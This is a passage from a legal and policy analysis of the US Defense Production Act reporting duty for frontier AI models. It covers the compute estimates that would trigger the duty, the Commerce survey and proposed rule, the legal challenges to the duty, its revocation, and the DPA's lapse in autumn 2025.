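| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
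| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |

GPT-4, the most powerful model on the market when Biden signed the order, had used about a fifth of the compute that would trigger the duty to report. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model to cross the threshold. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order. On these estimates, no model released to the public while the duty was in force had used enough compute to trigger it.

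Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, also crossed the threshold, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for about 102 days, though it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI thinks training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so that model may or may not have crossed the threshold.

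GPT-4.5 is the model for which it is hardest to tell whether training crossed the reporting threshold. The table puts it well below the threshold, but in a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI gives a likely range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Even the low end of both ranges gives about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI says it has better evidence for the size of the cluster and the length of the run than for the total compute, so GPT-4.5 may well have crossed the threshold.

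The duty covered planned and current training as well as finished models, so a company could have had something to report well before it released a model. At 40% utilisation, a training run the size of Grok-3's would take about 133 days on a cluster at the reporting threshold, or about 67 days on one twice as large, so xAI must have started well before the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. OpenAI probably also started training GPT-4.5 well before then. The duty was therefore likely to give the government its first information about such models months before the public saw them, which was one of the duty's main attractions.

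### The first demands, January 2024

The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the requirements within 90 days, but did not itself bind any company. An earlier president had delegated the section 705 power to Commerce, which had passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau used it on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

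Three days later the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the DPA "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information". It singled out safety test results and said companies now also had to report large computing clusters. It did not name the companies or say how many there were.

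In September 2024, the Bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) and confirmed that it had collected information through the January survey. It excused companies that had "already submitted complete information" from reporting the same things again. This is good evidence that the government got answers, but it doesn't show which companies replied, whether any refused, or what the Bureau learned about a particular model.

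The companies' answers probably contained more about plans, security and clusters than about finished models above the threshold. The Bureau wrote in September that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. That is a wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but the Bureau may have kept it wide to avoid hinting at what individual companies had told it.

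Section 705 requires the government to keep most of what it collects secret, and there are good reasons for this. A report explaining how a company guards its model weights would be useful to anyone planning to steal them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the reports were accurate, or whether they affected what the government did.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

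The January survey went only to companies the Bureau had picked. The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, would have required companies to identify themselves and report every quarter. It would have added a section on AI to the Bureau's regulations for industry surveys. Those surveys normally cover subjects such as employment, finances, supply chains and research spending, so questions about biological weapons tests would have been a considerable departure.

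Either of two "applicable activities" would have triggered reporting. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Intending to do either within the next six months would also have counted, which made the order's vague phrase "demonstrating an intent" specific.

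The process had several steps:

1. The company would email the Bureau by the quarterly deadline (15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October), listing its applicable activities, including those planned for the next six months.
2. The Bureau would send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it after the Bureau pointed this out.
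4. If the Bureau wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days to reply, though it could ask for longer.

A developer that decided in March to begin a training run above the threshold in September would have to notify the Bureau by 15 April, about five months before training began. If it then did nothing else that met the thresholds, it would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

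The Bureau's questions would cover the order's three subjects: training, weights and red-team results. The proposed rule added a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, along with activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The Bureau presented all four as requirements of the executive order, but the order lists only three. Since the questions could also go beyond the listed topics, the Bureau would have had wide freedom in what to ask.

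The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It defined companies broadly enough to include universities and research centres. It would not have covered a foreign developer training a model abroad. The Bureau expected only well-resourced technology companies to report, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one person. This is little work for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, so the paperwork was not a strong argument against the duty.

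The Bureau also changed some technical conditions. It raised the network speed in the cluster test and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so the test could have covered clusters spread over several nearby buildings. It specified that maximum speed meant speed "without sparsity", which excluded the higher figure that chipmakers often advertise by assuming the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. It still did not name a number format. It left models trained mainly on biological data for a separate survey.

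### Compute as a test of which models matter

The Bureau invited comments until 11 October 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. Later developments gave critics of these thresholds stronger evidence.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was among the most capable models in the world, but it very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers normally train a model on a huge body of data, called pre-training, and then refine it in post-training. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI had found better returns from spending more on post-training with a smaller model. It roughly estimates that new reasoning techniques could cut the compute needed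 for pre-training tenfold without any loss in performance. A developer could therefore build a better model while moving further below the reporting threshold.

The total compute used to train a model can be hard to define. The proposed rule counted later refinement as training and treated a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. But a developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the compute for the large model should then count towards the smaller model's total, and the Bureau's definition of training left this unclear.

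The threshold might also have caught too many models. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if existing trends continued, there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 (with a range of 61 to 528) by the start of 2030. Commerce could have raised the threshold as computing became cheaper, since the order required it to update the conditions regularly. That would have kept the number of reports manageable, but would not have covered capable models that needed less compute.

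These problems are serious when a rule is used to decide whether a company may release a model, but they matter less when it only requires companies to report information. A company that reported a harmless model lost some staff time, and a large developer whose best model fell below the threshold would often have had another model or a computing cluster to report. For a first attempt, 10^26 was a reasonable choice because it exempted almost every company in the country and was likely to cover the few building the largest models.

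### Reports without a power to stop a model

Under the reporting duty, a company could start a training run without permission and release a model without waiting for the government's response. The duty did not involve licensing, approving or stopping any model. It was much narrower than the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests, which described the order's measures as "the most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from the risks of AI.

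The order also did not set a standard that a model had to meet. If a company's testers found that its new model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, section 4.2(a) required the company to report the result and describe any measures it had taken, but did not require it to take any. A company that reported honestly and released the model the next day would have complied in full. The government would have needed the company's cooperation or some other legal power to prevent the release.

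The duty also depended largely on companies' own accounts. The order required only "information, reports, or records" and did not use the inspections and sworn testimony that section 705 also allows. Neither the order nor the proposed rule provided for government testers to examine a model and check the results.

Officials could still have learned from the reports that several companies were planning much larger models, or that one was guarding its weights badly, in time to raise the problem privately or ask Congress for new powers. The Bureau said it wanted the information partly to judge whether the defence industry could rely on these models and whether the government needed to invest in countering their dangers. The Bureau also meant this explanation to connect the reports to the purposes of the DPA, a connection that critics disputed.

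### The revocation of January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duty had existed for less than fifteen months, and the first survey had gone out just under a year before the revocation.

AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposed rule as not finalised in mid-November 2024. Commerce did not complete it in the two months that remained, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory. The order had called for information "on an ongoing basis", but the only collection the Bureau described was the survey of January 2024.

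The revocation of the 2023 order ended the instruction to collect reports on AI but not the underlying power to require them. Section 705 remained in force, as did the 2012 executive order that had delegated it to Commerce, so Trump's officials could have sent AI companies another survey immediately. Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation instead.

Congress did not vote on creating or ending the duty. Biden created it under a law that Congress had last renewed in 2018, before any company had trained a model of this kind. Trump ended it more than eight months before the DPA was next due to expire, so the sunset clause had no effect on it.

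## The dispute over whether the Act permits compelled AI reporting

President Trump's revocation ended the reporting duty without settling whether President Biden had the legal power to create it, so the question still matters for any later president who wants such reports. The Commerce Department argued that reports on frontier models would help it administer the DPA because the defence industry would come to rely on such models. Republican officials and free-market researchers objected that Biden was using a law about production to supervise a technology.

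Biden based the reporting duty on the information power in Title VII, not on the emergency powers to compel production in Title I, as Lawfare, a legal publication, points out. Critics often described the duty as a misuse of those emergency powers. Section 705, the Title VII provision, doesn't require a war, an emergency or a shortage. The dispute is over how closely a demand for information must relate to the rest of the Act.

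### What section 705 allows

The dispute mainly concerns three sentences in the U.S. Code section titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The first lets the president require reports from "any person" when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". Under the second, which Congress added in 2003, this power "includes" gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The third requires the president to issue regulations under which officials must, before using the power, define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no other responsible agency already has adequate data.

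The word "includes" makes industry studies one example of what section 705 allows, so a demand for information does not have to be part of such a study. But a demand made as part of a study is the safest legally, because Congress explicitly approved these studies. Commerce therefore described the quarterly reports in its proposed AI rule as an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry".

The third sentence poses a bigger problem for Commerce. The proposed rule let the Bureau of Industry and Security ask about more than the listed topics, so a company could have argued that officials had not defined the scope of the inquiry. This objection threatened only part of the rule, because Commerce could have answered it by limiting its questions to the listed topics.

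### Commerce's argument

Commerce set out its legal case in the Federal Register in September 2024. It began with the Act's definition of "national defense" and a policy statement in the Act that links the defence industry's strength to its international competitiveness. It argued that AI was already part of that industry. Makers of aircraft and tanks used AI models to improve how their equipment manoeuvred, makers of satellites and radar used them to separate signals from noise, and security companies used them to respond faster to cyberattacks. Commerce said frontier models could improve these products further, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether defence companies could depend on them.

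The connection to the Act was closer for some reports than for others:

| Information | Why Commerce wanted it | Connection to the DPA |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans and computing clusters | To decide whether the government should stimulate the development of models for defence companies | Close, since the answer could lead to loans or purchases under Title III |
| Tests of safety and reliability | To judge which models defence companies could use where an accident might kill someone | Fairly close for models they might buy |
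| Security of training and model weights | To judge whether an enemy could disable or manipulate a model | Fairly close, for the same reason |
| Tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking | To prepare the defence industry for enemies and non-state groups that use AI | Looser, since the danger exists whether or not the military uses the model |

For the last group, Commerce said the results would show whether the government needed to invest in countering dangerous abilities. That reasoning suggests Title III as the legal basis, but a more natural basis is the Act's definition of "national defense", which covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

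The examples of military AI that Commerce cited were mostly specialised systems, such as software that pilots a target drone. They did not show that defence companies were using models above the reporting threshold, which hardly any model had then reached. Commerce's case therefore depended on a forecast that such models would become important to defence. That forecast looks sound in hindsight, since by February 2026 the Pentagon had threatened to use the DPA to get Anthropic's models on its own terms.

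Commerce could also point to its long practice of compulsory surveys. The Bureau conducts them at the request of the armed forces, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and others, and some include non-standard questions suited to the industry. It planned to collect the AI reports under the White House budget office approval that already covered those surveys.

In 2011, according to the Hudson Institute, President Obama used section 705 to make telecommunications companies describe their networks, and Commerce asked them for a detailed account of their foreign-made hardware and software. This is a closer precedent for AI reporting than a survey of parts suppliers, because the government was investigating a security risk, Chinese espionage, rather than a shortage of equipment. But the 2011 demand did not require quarterly reports, and the fact that the government made it does not prove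 it was lawful.

Commerce also promised that section 705's confidentiality rules would protect everything it received. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, doubted that this was enough. At a hearing in March 2024, she said that hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email the previous year, and that a government list of AI computing sites could become a list of targets. This is a serious practical objection to collecting the information, but it has little bearing on whether section 705 allows the government to ask for it.

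Raimondo made a much thinner case than her department did. In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told her that the companies covered by the reporting duty had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain". According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), she replied that the technology was "not tanks and missiles" but that AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones mattered in the modern world. The foundation, a conservative group that opposed the duty, objected that semiconductors were a poor comparison because the government was trying to increase their supply. Raimondo argued that AI was important but did not explain how safety reports would help her administer the Act.

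### The objection that the duty was regulation

In February 2024 Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, led 20 states in a letter to Raimondo. According to his office's summary, the states held that the DPA lets a president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology. They accepted that AI might need regulation but argued that Congress had to authorise it.

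Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, broke this objection into three parts at the March hearing, printed as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024):

1. The United States led the world in AI, so there was no threat to the supply of AI for the Act to address.
2. Even if there were, making companies report would not increase production.
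3. Congress was considering 28 AI bills, and the president could not use the DPA to get ahead of it.

Chilson's first two points would also rule out many ordinary surveys. The government often surveys an industry to find out whether it has a supply problem, and a questionnaire never produces anything by itself. Title III sets conditions about shortfalls in industrial capacity, but section 705 does not. His third point is harder to dismiss, though it applies only if the reporting duty went beyond what Congress had already authorised.

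The order did not require companies to share their secrets "on a daily basis", as Mace said at the hearing, or to submit to red-team tests run by the government, as Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said. Chilson made a stronger objection, that the order contained "no limiting principle". If a technology's possible military value is enough to justify continuous reporting on its safety, a president could demand similar reports from companies working on robotics, gene editing or quantum computing.

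Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal case against the reporting duty in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra, then a Yale law student, accepted that section 705's "broad language" would give the president significant discretion over reporting by AI developers. But she argued that the information must help secure goods and services for the national defence, and that Biden's concerns about bias, fraud and labelling AI content had no clear connection with that goal.

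The passages she quotes on those subjects come from the order's general statements of purpose. Section 4.2(a), which created the duty, had a narrower stated aim, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. A court would probably give more weight to that wording, and to Commerce's detailed explanation, than to the order's introduction.

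Mehra proposed that a lawful order would need a concrete "nexus", or connection, with national defence, a specific threat, and measures tied to tangible defence needs. She took the idea of a nexus from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court case about an order President Bill Clinton issued under the Procurement Act, another broadly worded law. The court struck down the order because it conflicted with federal labour law, so the case is useful but does not settle how close a nexus must be.

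Her examples of lawful orders weaken her case against Biden's. She would allow a president to require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks by adversaries, and to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign threats. Requiring a company to test and retrain a model is more intrusive than requiring it to report tests it has already run. On her view, Biden's main mistake was his stated reason, and a president could fix much of it by describing the same reports as a defence against China.

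The critics were right that the duty resembled regulation in some ways. In a conventional survey, the government collects facts from an industry and then produces a study. Biden's order called for ongoing reports, including on what companies had done to make their products safer. But the duty set no standard and gave the government no power to block a model. The text of section 705 supports the January 2024 survey well. It also supports most of the proposed quarterly reports, but the support is less clear for the open-ended questions and for reporting on tests of how criminals might misuse a model.

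### The major questions doctrine

Even if the words of section 705 covered the duty, a court might have asked for clearer permission from Congress under the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court applies this doctrine when an agency claims an unusually important power under vague or old statutory language. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. It told judges to look at the "history and breadth" of the claimed power and its "economic and political significance", and to require clear authorisation from Congress if the power is extraordinary.

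A judge applying the doctrine to AI reporting would first consider its economic impact. Commerce expected the rule to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. The student loan plan that the Court rejected in 2023, partly because of its scale, would have cancelled about $430 billion of debt. Mehra suggested that reporting could also delay AI products, which might cost companies far more than the paperwork. But long delays seem unlikely, because companies did not have to wait for the government's approval before releasing a model.

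The political weight was greater. Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress, and 694 in 45 states in 2024. Legislators had not agreed on how to regulate AI, which is often a sign of a major question. Representative Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat who defended the duty, told a hearing that Biden had to act because "this is not a serious Congress", The Washington Times (2024) reported. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, another defender, told the same hearing that Biden had used the DPA "in absence of congressional action". Their argument explains why a president might want to act, but under the major questions doctrine it helps the duty's opponents, because it suggests that Biden made a decision that Congress had not yet made.

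The history of section 705 also supports both sides. The section has existed since 1950 and Commerce regularly uses it to require information, so a reporting duty is less surprising than an energy policy in an air pollution law. But requiring regular reports on the dangers of a commercial product was new. If a judge had found that novelty enough to make the duty a major question, section 705's general wording might not have been clear enough to authorise the whole rule. The 2003 sentence would protect a study of whether the AI industry could support defence, but a programme to monitor AI safety in general would be more open to legal challenge.

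Courts developed the doctrine for agencies, and Mehra wrote only that it was "not inconceivable" that they would extend it to executive orders. That uncertainty would have mattered little here, because Commerce, an agency, was imposing the duty. Courts' tendency to defer to presidents on national security could also limit the doctrine's reach. Mehra saw a reason to expect deference for a reporting order aimed at foreign threats in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), where the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several countries.

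The duty would probably have survived a challenge under this doctrine, mainly because it only required companies to provide information and cost them little. The doctrine is a greater threat to the Act's stronger powers. An article from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, describes a scenario in which large defence contractors sue to resist a wartime mobilisation under the DPA, and argues that they would have a strong case. A president who used the Act to license AI models would face the same problem.

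Mehra also cited *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. It shows that judges will check a president's claim to power even during a war. But Truman had no statute that authorised the seizure, whereas Biden relied on a section of the Act that gives the president power to demand information. The case supports a court's right to review the reporting duty more than it supports striking the duty down.

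### Loper Bright and the end of deference

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine. Under that doctrine, judges had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law it administered. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was the defendant because the case concerned fishing rules from another part of the Commerce Department.

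The decision came between the January survey and the proposed rule, so Commerce could no longer rely on *Chevron* when it published its legal case. If a company had challenged a final rule, the judge would first have decided, without deferring to Commerce, what it means for information to serve "the enforcement or the administration" of the DPA. A judge who thought those words covered only information that officials needed for a specific order, loan or study would have rejected many of the safety questions.

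Under a broader reading, the judge would rely on the words "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". *Loper Bright* recognises that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, and it mentions "appropriate" as a word that leaves an agency flexibility. The judge would then have to respect a reasonable choice about which facts to collect and how often, provided the choice stayed within the Act's limits and Commerce explained it properly.

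The end of *Chevron* therefore weakened Commerce's position on what the Act covers but left it considerable freedom to decide what to ask. It also became more important to document how each question related to the defence industry, and the September rule did this much better than the order.

### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Companies must nonetheless give the government much information, from tax returns to accident reports, and courts rarely treat this as a serious free speech problem. The main Supreme Court test for compelled commercial disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. It allows the government to require statements of uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate government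 interest and not too burdensome.

That test does not fit the AI reports neatly, since they were private submissions to an agency, not advertising. Two later cases show when a required report to the government can still raise constitutional problems. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court sided with the foundation, which later opposed the AI reporting duty, and rejected California's demand that charities give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names confidential, but the Court thought the demand might discourage people from supporting causes and was too broad for its purpose.

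In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced the companies to take positions on controversial political questions. California also planned to publish the reports, whereas Commerce normally could not publish reports it collected under section 705.

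Most of what Biden's order required was unlike either case. Companies had to report facts in which the government has a strong interest, such as the location of a computing cluster, the security around a model's weights and the result of a test for software vulnerabilities. Reporting these facts does not reveal who supports a cause or make a company take a political position. A court would very likely have upheld these requirements.

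Questions about political content would have been different. The order covered tests of whether a model could be used to "influence real or virtual events", and the proposed rule let the Bureau ask for other information about safety. Fox News quoted the 20 attorneys general as warning that the government could use its control over AI to censor responses "in the name of combatting 'disinformation'". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told members at the March hearing that officials with access to test data might informally pressure companies to change what their models said.

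Neither the order's reporting section nor the proposed rule required companies to suppress political answers, so the fear was about how the reporting power might be used later. If the Bureau had asked a developer how its model handled election claims, the developer would have had a plausible First Amendment defence to that question, but this would not have been a good reason to strike down the whole reporting duty.

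### No known court ruling

No court is known to have ruled on the reporting duty, and no prominent lawsuit has challenged it. Mehra, writing in the month Trump took office, discussed judicial review only as a possibility. A little-noticed case is possible, but a direct challenge from a major AI company would almost certainly have drawn wide coverage.

The companies had little reason to sue. Several had already promised the White House to test their models and share information about risks, and answering a confidential survey was cheaper than fighting the government in court. The quarterly rule was still a proposal, so most judges would have considered a challenge to it premature. A state would also have struggled to show that a duty imposed on AI companies harmed the state itself.

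A company that objected could have refused to answer. The Bureau could then have issued a subpoena and asked a federal judge to enforce it, or sought an injunction under section 706. The company could have argued its case in response. But wilful refusal can be prosecuted, which may have discouraged companies from refusing.

The revocation left no reporting duty to challenge. Trump's 2026 framework, described in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), is voluntary and has not created a new one.

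### What Congress did

On 26 January 2024, the day the Bureau sent its survey, AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) summarised a Politico report that the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were already trying to weaken the order. They were targeting its demand for information about models that used very large amounts of computing power.

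Two House hearings followed in March. On 12 March a subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee, which is responsible for renewing the Act, held *Mission Critical* (2024), a hearing on returning the Act's focus to national security. Americans for Prosperity described it as the House's first hearing on the DPA in more than a decade. In *Letter for the Record AFPF on the Defense Production Act*, Schmidt and Kimbrell (2024) told the subcommittee that the Act lacked checks and balances and that presidents had used it for purposes unrelated to defence. On 21 March Mace's subcommittee held its hearing on Biden's order. She called his use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal", but her subcommittee was not responsible for amending the Act.

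Mace also complained that the new powers had "no logical sunset", because AI was not a temporary emergency. But the reporting duty depended on a law that was due to expire in 18 months. When the law came up for renewal, members who thought the duty illegal could have added a sentence barring it, and those who supported Biden could have added one confirming it.

Congress enacted neither. The Congressional Research Service gave examples of bills from the 2023–24 Congress that would have changed the DPA, but none concerned AI. H.R. 7601 would have barred its use for electric vehicles, H.R. 7602 would have barred its use for solar panels, and H.R. 8313 would have sped up permits for DPA projects. The list was incomplete, so it may have omitted an AI bill, but no such bill became law.

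Outside Congress, the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called for more restrictions on the Act's definitions. *The White House Chapter*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, listed the DPA among the existing powers the White House could use on AI. Congress could have chosen between these positions when renewing the Act, but Trump had revoked the order by the time it began work on a renewal in 2025, so there was much less reason to argue about it. S. 1452, a bill to renew the Act for one year, would have changed only the expiry date.

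In a broader attempt to restrain the Act, a Louisiana Republican offered a Senate amendment on 30 June 2025 to prohibit the use of DPA funds without Congress's approval. It also failed, because the chair ruled it out of order and a motion to waive the budget rule that blocked it did not get the necessary 60 votes, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2772 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). The amendment would probably have had little effect on a reporting duty, which needs some staff time but no money from the DPA Fund.

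In March 2026, a House committee voted down an amendment to the Act that concerned a different AI dispute. The amendment from Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was meant to stop the government from blacklisting companies that refused to let it use their technology in certain ways, as Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reported.

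### Renewal and revocation compared

Congress soon noticed the reporting duty but had no quick way to end it. A separate bill would have needed the support of a Democratic Senate and Biden's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Congress can also cancel a new regulation by resolution, but the president can veto that too, and Commerce never issued a final rule to cancel. The Act's renewal would have given opponents more bargaining power, as it did in 1951, but only as the expiry date approached.

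| Event | Date | Time since Biden signed the order |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau sends the first survey | 26 January 2024 | Just under 3 months |
| Mace's hearing on the order | 21 March 2024 | Just under 5 months |
| Trump revokes the order | 20 January 2025 | Just under 15 months |
| DPA's expiry date under the 2018 renewal | 30 September 2025 | 23 months |
| End of section 705's extra two years | 30 September 2027 | 47 months |

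The last date depends on section 705 remaining in force after the rest of the Act expires, as Neenan and Nicastro concluded it would. If they are right, a president could have demanded AI reports until late 2027 even if Congress had refused to renew the DPA in 2025 specifically to stop the reporting. Congress would have had to amend section 705 to end the requirement sooner.

A president could revoke the order alone, but this happened as soon as it did only because Republicans won the 2024 election and their candidate had promised to repeal it. If the Democrats had kept the White House, Commerce would probably have completed the quarterly reporting rule, and the 2025 renewal would have been the first time Congress had to deal with the Act while a president was using it to regulate AI reporting.

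## The lapse of autumn 2025 and what expiry switches off

Congress had known since 2018 that most of the DPA would expire on 30 September 2025, but it did not renew those provisions in time. They lapsed for six weeks, until President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 12 November. Disagreement about AI does not seem to have contributed to the failure to renew.

### Why Congress missed the date

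On 10 April 2025 Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, introduced *S. 1452* (2025), the clean one-year extension. Congress had more than five months to pass it but did not. Three other proposals would also have extended the Act:

| Proposal | Extension | Position when the Act expired |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1452 | 1 year | Not passed |
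| H.R. 4609 | 6 years | Not passed |
| Section 6027 of the Senate's defence policy bill (NDAA) | 1 year | Not yet law |
| H.R. 5371, the House's stopgap funding bill | To 21 November 2025 | Passed by the House, blocked in the Senate |

Some members wanted to narrow the Act as well as extend it. A June 2025 discussion draft, posted by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), would have struck the words "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that a president could give an order priority only if he deemed it necessary for the national defence. It would also have removed the phrase that lets the energy power in section 101(c) override the rest of the Act.

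By mid-September the stopgap bill, H.R. 5371, was the only realistic way to meet the deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), the House passed the bill by 217 votes to 212 on 19 September, but it failed in the Senate that day and again on 30 September. Government funding and the DPA both expired at midnight, and the government shut down. Over the next five weeks the Senate failed 12 more times to take up the bill.

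The senators who blocked the bill were mostly Democrats trying to extend health insurance subsidies, and the DPA was a small part of the bill. The final version also extended the Act, and the Senate passed it by 60 votes to 40 on 10 November. This suggests that the Act expired because it was attached to a bill that was stalled for other reasons.

Members of Congress debated the DPA itself, but AI was not a visible part of that debate. In its December 2025 update, the Congressional Research Service gave Biden's support for clean energy and Trump's slowness to use the Act against COVID-19 as examples of members' complaints. Its February 2026 update listed bills that would stop presidents from denying Title III money to fossil fuel companies, add housing to the definition of "national defense" and give the chair of the Defense Production Act Committee more duties. The Service did not present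 either list as complete, so a member may have raised AI in private or in a minor bill, but a serious dispute over AI would probably have appeared in at least one of the updates.

### What stopped and what continued

Section 717, the sunset clause (50 U.S.C. 4564), determines most of the effects of expiry. It ends most of the Act, but under subsection (c), expiry does not affect the carrying out of "any contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" that the government entered into under the Act before the expiry date.

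If the Army had placed its DO-A7 order for radios in August 2025 and the manufacturer had accepted it, the manufacturer would still have had to put the radios ahead of unrated work on 1 October. It would also have kept its section 707 protection against lawsuits from customers whose orders were delayed.

But the Army could not have placed a second rated contract for more radios. It also could not have added a rating to a contract that lacked one, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert for contractors by the law firm Haynes Boone. The Army could still have bought radios by ordinary contract, but the manufacturer could have declined the order or filled other customers' orders first.

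Under Title III, agencies could likewise pay out money they had already committed but could not make new awards. Subsection (c) does allow new loan guarantees where an agency needs them to wind up old ones in an orderly way, and subsection (b) gives any agency created under an expired provision up to six months to close.

Under section 706(b), a lawsuit or prosecution can still go ahead after expiry if the liability or offence arose beforehand. The government could therefore have prosecuted a company in November for defying a rated order in August. Section 706 itself also expires, but 1 U.S.C. 109, a general federal law on temporary statutes, gives similar protection.

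A company that first defied an existing order in October would still have owed the work, and the government could have sued for it. But section 103, which makes disobedience a crime, had expired, so a prosecution for defiance during the lapse would probably have failed.

### New orders under old contracts

The Pentagon often buys through indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts, which set the terms in advance and let officials place separate orders as needs arise. The lapse raised the question of whether an official could place a new rated order in October under a contract that had been rated before the lapse.

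Haynes Boone concluded that agencies "are arguably permitted" to place new orders under existing contracts after the lapse, because a new order is part of carrying out the original contract. The contractor agreed to accept such orders when it signed, and the Act's text protects the carrying out of the contract without distinguishing old orders from new ones.

There is a reasonable counterargument. A framework contract usually commits the government to buy only a small minimum, so an order above that minimum creates a new obligation. A new rating on that order can displace commercial work that was unaffected before the lapse. If every such order counted as carrying out an old contract, an agency with enough large frameworks could keep using the priority power for years after Congress had ended it.

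The first reading fits the words of subsection (c) better, at least for orders of the kind and quantity the framework anticipated. The contractor also wanted the business, so it would have had little reason to resist. Section 707 protects those who comply even with invalid orders, so accepting a doubtful rating was probably safer than refusing it. The question would matter more to the contractor's suppliers, who had agreed to nothing in advance and might receive a rated order for parts during the lapse.

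No court is known to have decided the point. The answer could affect many purchases. Haynes Boone reported that the Government Accountability Office counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, an average of about 357,000 a year, or roughly 41,000 every six weeks.

### Little evidence of harm

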